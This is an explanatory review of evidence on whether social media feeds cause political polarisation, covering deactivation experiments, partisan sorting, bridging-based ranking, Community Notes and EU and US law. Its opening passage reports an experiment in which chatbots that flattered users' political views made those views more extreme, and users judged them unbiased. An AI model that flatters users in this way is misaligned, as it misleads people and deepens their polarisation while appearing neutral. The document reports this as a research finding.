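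In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of such agreement in three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a chatbot that flattered people's views made those views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the flattering chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the challenging one biased. People who can choose their chatbot may therefore pick the one that makes their views more extreme, much as Milli's participants dropped tweets by their opponents.

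This supports the distribution explanation, because the agreeable chatbot's effect came from giving each person a one-sided selection of facts. But the experiments measured opinions on issues soon after the conversation. They do not show whether people who talk to an agreeable chatbot come to dislike the other party, or how far ordinary chatbots tailor political answers to users outside a study.

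## Leaving the platform, national trends and what creators post

The feed experiments kept people on a platform and changed part of what they saw. Some researchers have instead paid people to leave, which removes the hostile posts, the ranking algorithm and the mix of sources at once.

### Paying people to leave

In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger version with Meta, on people who used Facebook or Instagram for more than 15 minutes a day (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024).

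The researchers paid a random 27% of participants (the treated group) $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest (the control group) $25 to stay off for one. The short break gave the control group a similar experience and left five weeks in which only the treated group was away. Some people logged in anyway, but the treated group's daily use was about 83% lower than the control group's. The estimates adjust for this to give the effect of not using the platform at all.

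| Experiment | Participants | Affective polarisation | Issue polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,897 | Down 0.06 SD, not significant | Down 0.10 SD, significant |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Down 0.031 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.062), not significant after correction for multiple tests | No significant change, and no effect above 0.04 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Down 0.030 SD (from a fall of 0.064 to a rise of 0.003), not significant | No significant change, and no effect above 0.04 SD |

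All three estimates show a fall in affective polarisation. Pooling the two from 2020, and treating the samples as independent, gives a fall of 0.03 SD (p ≈ 0.01). Nobody registered that test in advance, so it is only suggestive, but a small effect fits the data better than no effect. A change of 0.03 SD equals about a year and a half of the US trend, which is 0.021 SD a year.

The fall in issue polarisation found in 2018 did not recur in 2020. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people were saturated with political news from other sources during a presidential race, or that the two surveys asked about different issues. The 2018 sample was also about a seventh of the size of the 2020 Facebook sample, so chance could account for some of the difference.

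### What leaving can and can't show

Leaving Facebook removes everything on it that affects a person's politics, so the experiment limits how much harmful content and distribution together could have done in five weeks. Even the far end of the Facebook interval, 0.062 SD, equals only about three years of the US trend.

That limit applies to the platform's net effect. If hostile posts added 0.05 SD of dislike and friendly contact with acquaintances took away 0.02, leaving would reduce dislike by 0.03 SD. Leaving would have the same effect if one-sided sources added 0.03 and hostile posts added nothing. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, and it can't rule out larger effects that cancel each other out.

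People who leave one platform also spend some of the freed time on other apps. Among Facebook users who let the researchers track their phones, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook, and those who left spent about 11 of those minutes on Instagram, other social apps and news apps. Those who left Instagram replaced more than half of their lost time this way, nearly all of it on other social apps. If the replacement apps also polarise people, the experiments understate the effect of social media as a whole.

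On the knowledge questions, people who left Facebook were less likely to believe three false claims, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Their overall improvement in spotting misinformation was not significant after correction, and they also knew less about real news. False posts may have changed some beliefs in those weeks while hardly changing how people felt about the other party.

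These results don't fit well with the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, in which a week with fewer hostile posts warmed people towards the other party by 2.11 degrees. That is about 0.08 SD on the 1978 spread of the thermometer gap, which is larger than any effect of leaving Facebook altogether that is consistent with the data. The X estimate may be too large, because participants had unusually political feeds and the result was only just significant. The longer experiment by Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 SD, which agrees much better with the deactivation results.

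Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about one in 200 agreed to take part and leave. Those willing to give up Facebook for $150 may be people it affects less.

### Other countries

Deactivation had little effect on polarisation in two other democracies. In France, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports essentially no effect on partisan or ideological polarisation, or on the difference in warmth towards citizens with and without an immigrant background. Most of the estimates were close to zero.

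Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, asked people in Brazil to give up multimedia content on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. WhatsApp conversations have no engagement-ranked feed, so this is closer to a test of harmful content, here false rumours, than of ranking. Another version of the paper, *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, reports that participants saw significantly fewer false rumours but polarisation did not change significantly.

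Leaving a platform can also worsen feelings towards other groups. In 2019, Nejla Ašimović and colleagues paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left thought less well of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed people's home areas were. For people who live among their own group, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet members of other groups, so leaving it reduces their exposure to them.

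Ašimović is now co-leading a much larger test, described in Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*. More than 8,000 people in 23 countries are expected to cut their use for two weeks. The experiment measures exposure to online hostility and attitudes between groups, and compares countries by income, inequality and democracy. The team planned to collect data throughout 2026. In November, Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror*, an account of a conversation with co-author Jay Van Bavel, listed sleep among the largest effects but gave no result for attitudes between groups.

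### Which Americans polarised most

The experiments lasted weeks or months, but national surveys cover decades. In a 2017 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined eight measures of polarisation from the ANES surveys, including affective polarisation, straight-ticket voting and the consistency of people's opinions. As one of them explains in Stanford Magazine's *Is social media to blame*, polarisation rose most in the groups that used social media least. Americans over 65 polarised more than those under 40.

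This is good evidence that people's own use of social media did not cause most of the rise. It is weaker evidence that social media contributed little, because the comparison assumes that other causes affected old and young people equally. An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison could mislead if, for instance, television polarised older people more.

| | Over 65 | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
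| Share using social media | 20% | 80% |
| Rise caused by television | 9 points | 1 point |
| Rise caused by social media (5 points per user) | 1 point | 4 points |
| Total rise | 10 points | 5 points |

In this example, the group that uses social media least polarises twice as much as the other group. If the two groups are the same size, social media still causes a third of the overall rise.

The age pattern may also have changed. Older people have since joined Facebook in large numbers, and Zaman and colleagues found that they follow more politics there than young people do. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation somewhat more among people above the median age. This is the opposite of what the earlier age pattern would suggest, though it is one of many subgroup results and could be due to chance.

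Boxell and colleagues' comparison of twelve wealthy countries poses another problem for both explanations. Over four decades, affective polarisation rose most in the United States and less in five other countries. It fell in six, including Britain, Germany, Norway and Sweden, even though internet use spread in all of them. Internet access alone is evidently not enough to polarise a country, but it might do so under certain conditions, such as a two-party system whose parties already differ sharply.

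The evidence from timing is also mixed. Americans' warmth towards the other party was falling long before Facebook opened to the public in 2006, so platforms can't have started that decline. Issue polarisation, measured with Young and colleagues' clustering method, rose almost entirely after 2008. That fits the spread of social media better, although a financial crisis and much else happened in those years.

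### Partisan sorting

Sorting is the main explanation that doesn't depend on harmful posts or feeds. Over several decades, liberals gathered in the Democratic Party and conservatives in the Republican Party. This can increase dislike between the parties even if nobody changes their opinions or becomes less tolerant of people who disagree.

Suppose that everyone rates people who share their ideology at 70 degrees on a feeling thermometer and people who don't at 30. At first, 60% of Democrats are liberal and 60% of Republicans are conservative. The average person shares an ideology with 52% of their own party and 48% of the other, so they rate their own party at 50.8 degrees and the other at 49.2. If sorting raises both 60% figures to 90%, the ratings become 62.8 and 37.2. The gap between them grows from 1.6 to 25.6 degrees, although only people's party membership has changed.

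*The Rise of Affective Polarization* measures how far sorting accounts for the rise in affective polarisation, using US data from 1952 to 2020. Sorting by social characteristics hardly grew and explains at most 2.5% of the rise since 1980. Sorting by attitudes has grown substantially since 1972 and can explain 53% to 63%. Panel surveys and a meta-analysis of earlier experiments suggest that the link is causal.

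The larger share may be slightly too high. The measure of attitudes includes feelings about social groups, as well as policy opinions and whether people call themselves liberal or conservative. Feelings about groups are already close to affective polarisation, so part of the relationship may come from overlap between the two measures.

Sorting alone also doesn't explain why Americans' ratings of their own party stayed at about 70 degrees while their ratings of the other party fell by more than half. In the example, people warm towards their own party as much as they cool towards the other, so something else must have cooled people towards both parties, or towards opponents in particular.

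Sorting began decades before platforms existed, but in Törnberg's model digital media speed it up by letting people copy distant allies. So although an estimated 53% to 63% of the rise came through sorting, some of the later sorting may have happened online.

### What ranking teaches the people who post

Everyone in an experiment reads posts by the same politicians, journalists and influencers. If ranking has changed how those people write, the change reaches both the treated and control groups, as well as people who have left the platform but still hear politicians on television.

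Ranking can affect people through their own feeds (*d*) and through the supply of posts and news (*s*). The control group experiences both effects. People whose feeds stop being ranked, or who leave the platform, avoid *d* but still experience nearly all of *s*. The experiment measures the difference between the groups, which is about *d* whether *s* is zero or twenty times the size of *d*.

The political scientist Kevin Munger made this objection to the Meta experiments in 2023. In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, he argues that a feed matches producers with consumers, as a market does, and that both adapt to what they learn from it. Media companies follow the figures the platform gives them, and individuals come to crave the response they get. Munger thinks this feedback is by far the largest effect of social media, and that even Meta's experiments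 could not manipulate it. He bases the claim about its size on his own model of supply and demand, not on a measurement.

Clementson describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. This helps explain how it could have weak effects on individual readers but serious effects on what there is to read. If hostile politicians get more attention than courteous ones, they may win more nominations and donations and replace them, making politics more hostile even if no one changes their style.

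About 10% of US accounts produce 97% of political posts, according to a figure from Van Bavel reported by Sustainable Media Center, so relatively few people would need to change what they post.

### What each platform rewards

Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, tries to measure the incentives these people face. For X, Bluesky and Mastodon (a network of independently run servers), he trained language models to predict a post's engagement from its text alone, after allowing for the size of the author's audience and the time of posting. He then examined which features of the text raised the predicted engagement.

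Users on X shared posts more when they contained insults, attacks on identity or toxicity, and less when they contained respect, reasoning or nuance. Bluesky users were more likely to share neutral, less emotional posts, and Mastodon users were more likely to share posts with reasoning and compassion. Likes were more similar across the three platforms and went to personal, positive posts. Politicians on X therefore get different signals about what people approve of and what spreads.

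Törnberg also had software rewrite political posts to make them more engaging. Versions that were free to drift from the original gained much more predicted engagement than those that had to keep the facts, but they became more moralising and less civil. This shows how posts would tend to change if someone wrote them for engagement, but not that politicians do this. Törnberg says the method can't identify effects on what people produce.

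Two of his results complicate the case against ranking algorithms. On X, a post's view count, which is closer to what the algorithm controls, was associated more with analytical language than with open antagonism. On Mastodon, which has no central recommender, a post's text still strongly predicted its engagement. Some of the pressure on creators must therefore come from audiences and visible share counts, and a chronological feed would not remove that part.

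### Did anyone change what they posted?

The most direct evidence dates from 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that start conversations. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company. In one from 2019, Facebook researchers passed on complaints from European political parties that the change had pushed them towards negative posts and more extreme positions. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the algorithm.

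That figure comes from people who had direct knowledge of their own decisions, but it is one team's estimate, with no published count of posts, and parties have a motive to blame a platform for their tone. European politics may also have become angrier for other reasons between 2018 and 2019. The estimate is decent evidence that some parties believed the ranking rewarded negativity and acted on that belief, but poor evidence of how much the average party changed.

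Other evidence supports separate steps in the chain. PsyPost's *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* reports researchers' suggestion that Facebook's changes may have helped prioritise posts expressing out-group animosity. This concerns what Facebook rewarded, and doesn't show whether creators responded. Zaman and colleagues found a larger political share of posts after the 2018 change, but that doesn't settle the question either, since it probably came from non-political pages posting less.

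Fieldwork shows that people respond to metrics in general. Törnberg cites interviews in which creators describe guessing a platform's rules from changes in their numbers, and studies of newsrooms where audience dashboards changed what editors considered a successful story. Politicians probably respond to such signals too, but no one has measured how much hostility this has added on any platform.

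### When distribution produces the harmful content

If the supply argument is right, the two explanations describe different stages of the same process. Ranking rewards hostile posts, so people write more of them, and readers learn to dislike the other party from reading them. If an experiment hid those posts and dislike fell, the result would support the content explanation, although ranking had caused people to write them. Even users of a chronological feed would see more hostility than before.

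A content rule applied across a platform could also change what people post, as ranking does, because removing or demoting hostile posts gives authors less reason to write them. This mechanism differs from the one in the browser experiment, where people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote fewer themselves. The mix of posts might also be slow to recover after a platform changed its ranking, much as X users kept following the accounts that the algorithm had shown them.

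To detect the supply effect, researchers would have to randomise authors. A platform could give extra reach to civil posts by a random half of its politicians and news pages, then compare what the two halves wrote over the following months. Authors in the control half might copy the others, which would shrink the difference, so randomising whole countries or regions that share few authors would be better.

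Without a platform's cooperation, researchers could use changes to its ranking algorithm whose dates are known. Many politicians post on several platforms. If their posts on X became calmer after X changed how much weight its algorithm gave replies in 2026, while their posts elsewhere did not, the algorithm would be a likely cause. This comparison controls for changes in a politician's mood or in the news, but not for staff who post the same text everywhere.

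Linking the supply of posts to political dislike across a whole country is much harder. Suppose a platform changed its ranking in ten countries and not in ten others, and researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each country before and after. Because of sampling error alone, they would more likely than not miss an effect smaller than about 0.04 SD, which equals nearly two years of change at the US rate. Larger surveys would reduce that error, but elections, scandals and recessions would still change dislike by different amounts in different countries, regardless of the ranking.

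## What the evidence implies for platform design and law

Platforms and lawmakers have to choose interventions before anyone can measure how ranking changes what people write. The table compares six, each of which makes sense only if a particular explanation of polarisation is correct.

| Measure | Explanation it assumes | Effect on affective polarisation | Cost in engagement | Who judges the posts |
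|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful posts | Harmful content | No published result for users' posts | Time on Facebook down 9% | Moderators or a classifier |
| Demoting hostile posts | Harmful content, perhaps amplified by ranking | Small fall | No clear loss of time | A classifier |
| Rebalancing sources | Segregated exposure | No detectable change | Fewer clicks and shares in total | Nobody, but software estimates the politics of users and sources |
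| Adding news | Segregated exposure, or too little reliable information | Small fall | No clear loss of time, but a worse user experience | Whoever lists the outlets |
| Ranking by approval across groups | Amplification of one-sided posts | No significant change in one test | About half a minute a day less on X | Users, or a model that predicts their approval |
| Offering a chronological feed | Amplification by ranking | No detectable change | Time down by about a fifth when researchers imposed it | Nobody |

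Removal restricts speech the most, because nobody can read the post afterwards. Platforms can therefore use it only on posts that they could defend banning, which rules out most AAPA posts. They can demote far more posts, but authors may never learn that a post dropped from fifth place to fiftieth, whereas they usually notice when one is removed. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post for breaking their rules. A platform may not have to give reasons if it gives hostile posts a low score without banning them.

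Rebalancing means the platform doesn't have to judge speech, but it has to estimate everyone's politics, and it demotes harmless posts along with hostile ones. Adding news takes less reach from other authors, but somebody has to choose the outlets, and Americans disagree about who could do that fairly. In a YouGov poll, 45% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats called political bias among fact-checkers a very serious problem, while 35% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats said the same of the spread of misinformation.

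A chronological feed doesn't require anyone to judge which posts are harmful, and the people posting lose only the reach that ranking gave them. However, it doesn't remove hostility that comes from the accounts people follow. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center calls such feeds a "copout" and points out that messaging services in Kenya, India and Brazil share many of the problems of ranked feeds. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argues that platforms don't have to choose between today's default feeds and chronological ones, because they could rank posts in many better ways.

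### How bridging-based ranking works

The best-developed alternative is bridging-based ranking, an idea set out in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define its goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which does not require people to agree. Applied to a feed, their framework has four steps:

1. The platform estimates who usually agrees with whom, from records such as likes and follows.
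2. It gives each post a signal of how likely the post is to bridge those divisions.
3. It adds that signal to the post's score, alongside the usual predictions of engagement.
4. It checks whether relations between the groups improve, and adjusts the signal if they do not.

The signal can come from a classifier's score of the text or from surveys, such as a feeling thermometer question inside the feed. It can also come from patterns of reaction, especially approval from people who normally disagree with the author. *Bridging Systems* treats exposure alone to the other side's posts as a questionable signal, partly because of the backlash that Bail and colleagues found.

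The simplest way to use approval is to rank each post by its lowest approval rate in any group, as described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). Suppose a platform has two groups of equal size and three posts, with these invented approval rates.

| Post | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Lowest in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group B's party | 84% | 6% | 45% | 6% |
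| Plan to shorten hospital queues | 38% | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Cat video | 48% | 46% | 47% | 46% |

A feed that predicts what each user will like puts the attack first for everyone in group A. The attack is also more popular overall than the hospital plan. Ranking posts by their approval in the group that likes them least puts the plan above the attack, because the plan's lowest approval is 38% and the attack's is 6%.

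Ranking posts by approval across groups can put a cat video first, which is a weakness. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that the method may promote shallow posts. A platform could reduce the problem by comparing political posts only with one another, but it would then need a way to identify them.

### Community Notes

X already uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, though to choose notes rather than to rank feeds. Users write short notes adding context to posts, and other users rate them. X displays a note only if people with differing viewpoints find it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula for predicting a rating, which in words is

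rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, without using data on which party anyone supports. It then scores the note mainly on its helpfulness, meaning the part of its support that the raters' viewpoints don't explain.

Suppose that 900 left-wing people, with a viewpoint of +1, and 100 right-wing people, with a viewpoint of −1, rate two notes. For simplicity, the average and generosity terms are zero. A partisan note gets approval from 90% of the left and 10% of the right, while a balanced note gets 60% from each. Overall, 82% of raters approve of the partisan note and 60% approve of the balanced one. The formula gives the partisan note a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The balanced note gets a helpfulness of 0.6 and a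 slant of zero, so it ranks higher even though the left outnumbers the right by nine to one.

The original paper on the system, *Birdwatch* (2022), reported surveys in which people of different political affiliations found the selected notes helpful more consistently than notes selected without bridging. Outsiders can also reproduce the system's decisions from public code and data, according to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024). Community Notes is therefore good evidence that a platform can calculate approval across groups on a large scale. It is not evidence about polarisation, because the surveys asked about notes, not about feelings towards the other party. The nearest test of a bridging feed, the diverse-approval method that Stray and colleagues tried, used a language model's predictions of approval instead of real votes.

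X scores notes using only one dimension of viewpoint, to avoid fitting noise in the data. A note that pleases both left and right could still divide people along another line, such as religion or region. This limit would matter more in a feed, and even more in countries with several large parties.

### Objections to ranking by political tone

A platform that demotes hostile political posts is choosing what kind of politics people see. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* makes this objection to bridging. The objection also applies to demoting AAPA posts, because one of the eight AAPA factors is opposition to bipartisanship. A campaigner who thinks their party should never compromise on abortion is taking a legitimate democratic position. That alone would not make a post count as AAPA, but angry campaigners for unpopular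 causes would probably cross the threshold more often than contented moderates.

Supporters of bridging reply that every feed favours something. This is a good reply to anyone who defends engagement ranking as neutral, since switching on X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right, but it is a weaker reason for a company to favour a political tone on purpose. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that the technology could be used to worsen conflict as well as reduce it. They also cite a study in which an intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so a platform that aimed only at warmer feelings could do harm without the company noticing. They suggest that representative groups of users, such as citizens' assemblies, could decide how far a system should bridge. Publishing the ranking rule and letting people switch it off would also help.

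Classifiers could also treat the two sides unequally. Suppose each side writes 1,000 political posts, 200 of them hostile. The classifier catches 160 of the hostile posts on each side but wrongly flags 5% of side A's polite posts and 15% of side B's, perhaps because it misreads side B's slang. It then demotes 200 posts by side A and 280 by side B, 40% more, although both sides were equally hostile. Piccardi and colleagues compared effects on readers from the two parties but not on authors, so their results do not rule this out.

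A platform could check for this by having people from both parties label a sample of posts and then publishing the error rates for each side. An accurate classifier would still demote more posts from whichever side wrote more hostile ones. Messing suspects Facebook's rule enforcement affected conservatives this way in 2020. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the rule is a good one, which can't be determined by auditing the software.

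Ranking by approval needs no judgement about a post's tone, but Thorburn and Ovadya, writing for Harvard's Nieman Lab, raise the possibility that bridging amplifies mainstream views at the expense of minority ones. Using hostility or approval only to break ties, as Milli and colleagues did with hostility, would limit any such harm, but presumably also the benefit.

Users may also like the changed feed less. Stray and colleagues found this mainly when they added unfamiliar posts, so few users may mind if platforms demote hostile ones. The commercial objection is stronger, because a platform that acted alone could lose viewing time and advertising to its rivals. Ovadya and Thorburn expect bridging to be hardest to maintain where platforms compete for attention.

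### What people say they want, and the default

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%, and their views matter disproportionately because they see the most posts. In another YouGov survey, 76% said it was a good idea for platforms to show posts chronologically, and 48% said the same of ordering them by algorithm. Some people evidently approved of both, so this looks more like support for having a choice than a wish to abandon ranking.

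People's behaviour does not match the first poll. Only about a quarter of the American X users in the study by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the chronological feed, although it was one tab away. Perhaps people enjoy ranked feeds more than they admit, or perhaps they rarely change a default.

An optional feed can do little to reduce polarisation across a whole population. Suppose a redesigned feed narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees for anyone who used it, and a tenth of users chose it. The average gap would narrow by 0.15 degrees, which would offset about three months of the US trend. If the same feed were the default and everybody kept it, the effect would be ten times as large. Changing the default gets most of the benefit, but it also makes the choice for people who never asked for it, so the objection about steering opinion is strongest here.

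### The Digital Services Act

The DSA places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 (in the text from the Council of the European Union) requires them to assess each year the "systemic risks" that their services create. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Polarisation would fit most naturally in the second category, although the article does not name it. For every risk, a platform must consider the design of its recommender systems (the Act's term for ranking algorithms) as well as its content moderation. The Act therefore covers both explanations without choosing between them.

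Article 35 requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", with particular attention to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. Its examples include removing illegal hate speech faster, and testing and adapting recommender systems. The word "effective" makes the experiments legally relevant. A platform would have little evidence that rebalancing sources reduces polarisation. It would have some evidence for demoting hostile posts, though the effect is small, and it would have to explain why lawful political posts deserved less reach. Removing those posts would be harder to justify, because removal restricts speech more and no similar evidence supports it.

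Article 38 deals only with distribution. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that is not based on profiling. The version in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* also covers the largest search engines. The option could be a chronological feed, but a feed that shows everyone the most popular posts would also seem to qualify. Burton and colleagues found that such a feed polarised beliefs less than a personalised one. A bridging feed might not qualify, because estimating people's viewpoints from their votes looks a lot like profiling.

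The main test of Article 38 so far is the case that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought against Meta shortly before the Netherlands' general election in October 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled that this broke the Act, and ordered Meta to remember users' choice of feed and make the non-profiled option easy to find. Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in March (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026) and, according to Fabbri, doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, Meta by then no longer disputed that it had broken the Act and argued mainly about procedure.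 Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in May.

Fabbri notes that the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has not explained what an accessible option should look like, and asks whether people would use one. The Dutch change would be a good test, since Meta made it in the Netherlands but not in neighbouring countries. A large effect on polarisation is unlikely, given the results of the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram.

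The Commission's findings about feeds have mostly concerned harms other than polarisation. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced a case about "rabbit holes", in which the algorithm shows more and more of whatever a user interacts with. The case concerns harm to mental health from repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image. None of those videos need break a rule on its own, so the case rests on the same logic as the distribution explanation of polarisation. In July the Commission's preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram also covered highly personalised recommendations, on the ground that they encourage compulsive use.

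*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, identifies children's safety as the clear priority. The Commission has also opened investigations closer to politics, one in December 2024 into TikTok's handling of risks to elections and another, extended in January 2026, into X's recommender system.

A company can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to its announcement of a separate case about scam advertisements (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). In a case about polarisation, the Commission would first have to show that a platform had misjudged a risk to civic discourse, which is difficult while the best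 estimates of the effect on polarisation are so small.

Article 40 may help more in the long run. It lets regulators require platforms to explain how they design and test their recommender systems, and lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, recommends such access over measures against malicious foreign accounts, such as X's labels showing the country an account posts from. Becker treats the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues as proof that X's ranking drives hostility, but the experiment did not establish how many of the hostile posts X's algorithm had added, which platform data could show.

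### US law

American law gives platforms wide freedom over both content and distribution. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act does not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects platforms that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. A platform therefore faces little legal risk whether it leaves a hostile post up or takes it down.

According to Change Research (2026), a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill in December 2025 to repeal Section 230 entirely. Repeal would probably do little to reduce polarisation. It would remove a defence, but plaintiffs would still need a legal claim, and the First Amendment protects most insults aimed at a political party. Platforms might respond by removing more posts that could be defamatory, but these only partly overlap with the posts that make people dislike the other side.

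In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate political speech. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. A law that required platforms to rebalance sources, demote hostile posts or promote posts that appeal across political divides would therefore face serious constitutional problems.

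The majority left open the status of feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that ranks by political tone applies its own standard, so it has a strong claim to protection from government interference, while one that only predicts clicks may have a weaker claim. If states can regulate any ranking, it is probably ranking based purely on engagement. Requiring platforms to offer a chronological option seems easier to defend than regulating what the main feed contains, but Change Research reports that judges have struck down laws restricting algorithmic feeds even for young users.

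Treating a feed as the platform's own speech could also weaken the protection of Section 230, which covers what other people say. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* and allowed a mother to sue over the death of her daughter, who had seen videos of a dangerous challenge in her feed. The ruling binds only a few states and concerned physical harm, so it offers no obvious route for a claim about polarisation. But it shows courts beginning to separate hosting a post from recommending it, which is also the distinction between the two explanations of polarisation.

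### Meta's changes in January 2025

With so little legal constraint, American platforms can freely change both moderation and ranking. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and replace it with notes written by users, like those on X. It relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender, and focused its automated systems on illegal material and the most serious violations. It also said it would stop limiting political content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and would recommend more of it to people who seemed interested.

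Within a few months, Meta began relaxing its content rules, recommending more political posts, and adding notes chosen because people from different groups approved of them. If harmful content causes polarisation, the looser rules should make it worse. Recommending more politics changes who is shown what, and because hostile posts are mostly political, it may expose people to more hostility even without the looser rules. The notes might help a little. Because the changes began so close together, a later rise or fall in dislike between political groups would not show which of them was responsible.

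In May 2025, Meta reported about half as many mistaken removals in the United States as before, and small increases in how often people saw bullying and violent material. These figures count only what breaks Meta's rules, and Meta had narrowed its rules on hateful conduct. A post that broke the rules in December but not in February would drop out of the count even if people still saw it. Researchers would need to apply one fixed definition to posts from before and after the change. They would also need to survey users separately on how they feel about the other party, since none of Meta's figures measures dislike.

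The changes also make the 2020 experiments by Guess, Nyhan and their colleagues a less reliable guide to Facebook today. Their null results might not recur on a platform that removes less content and recommends more politics.
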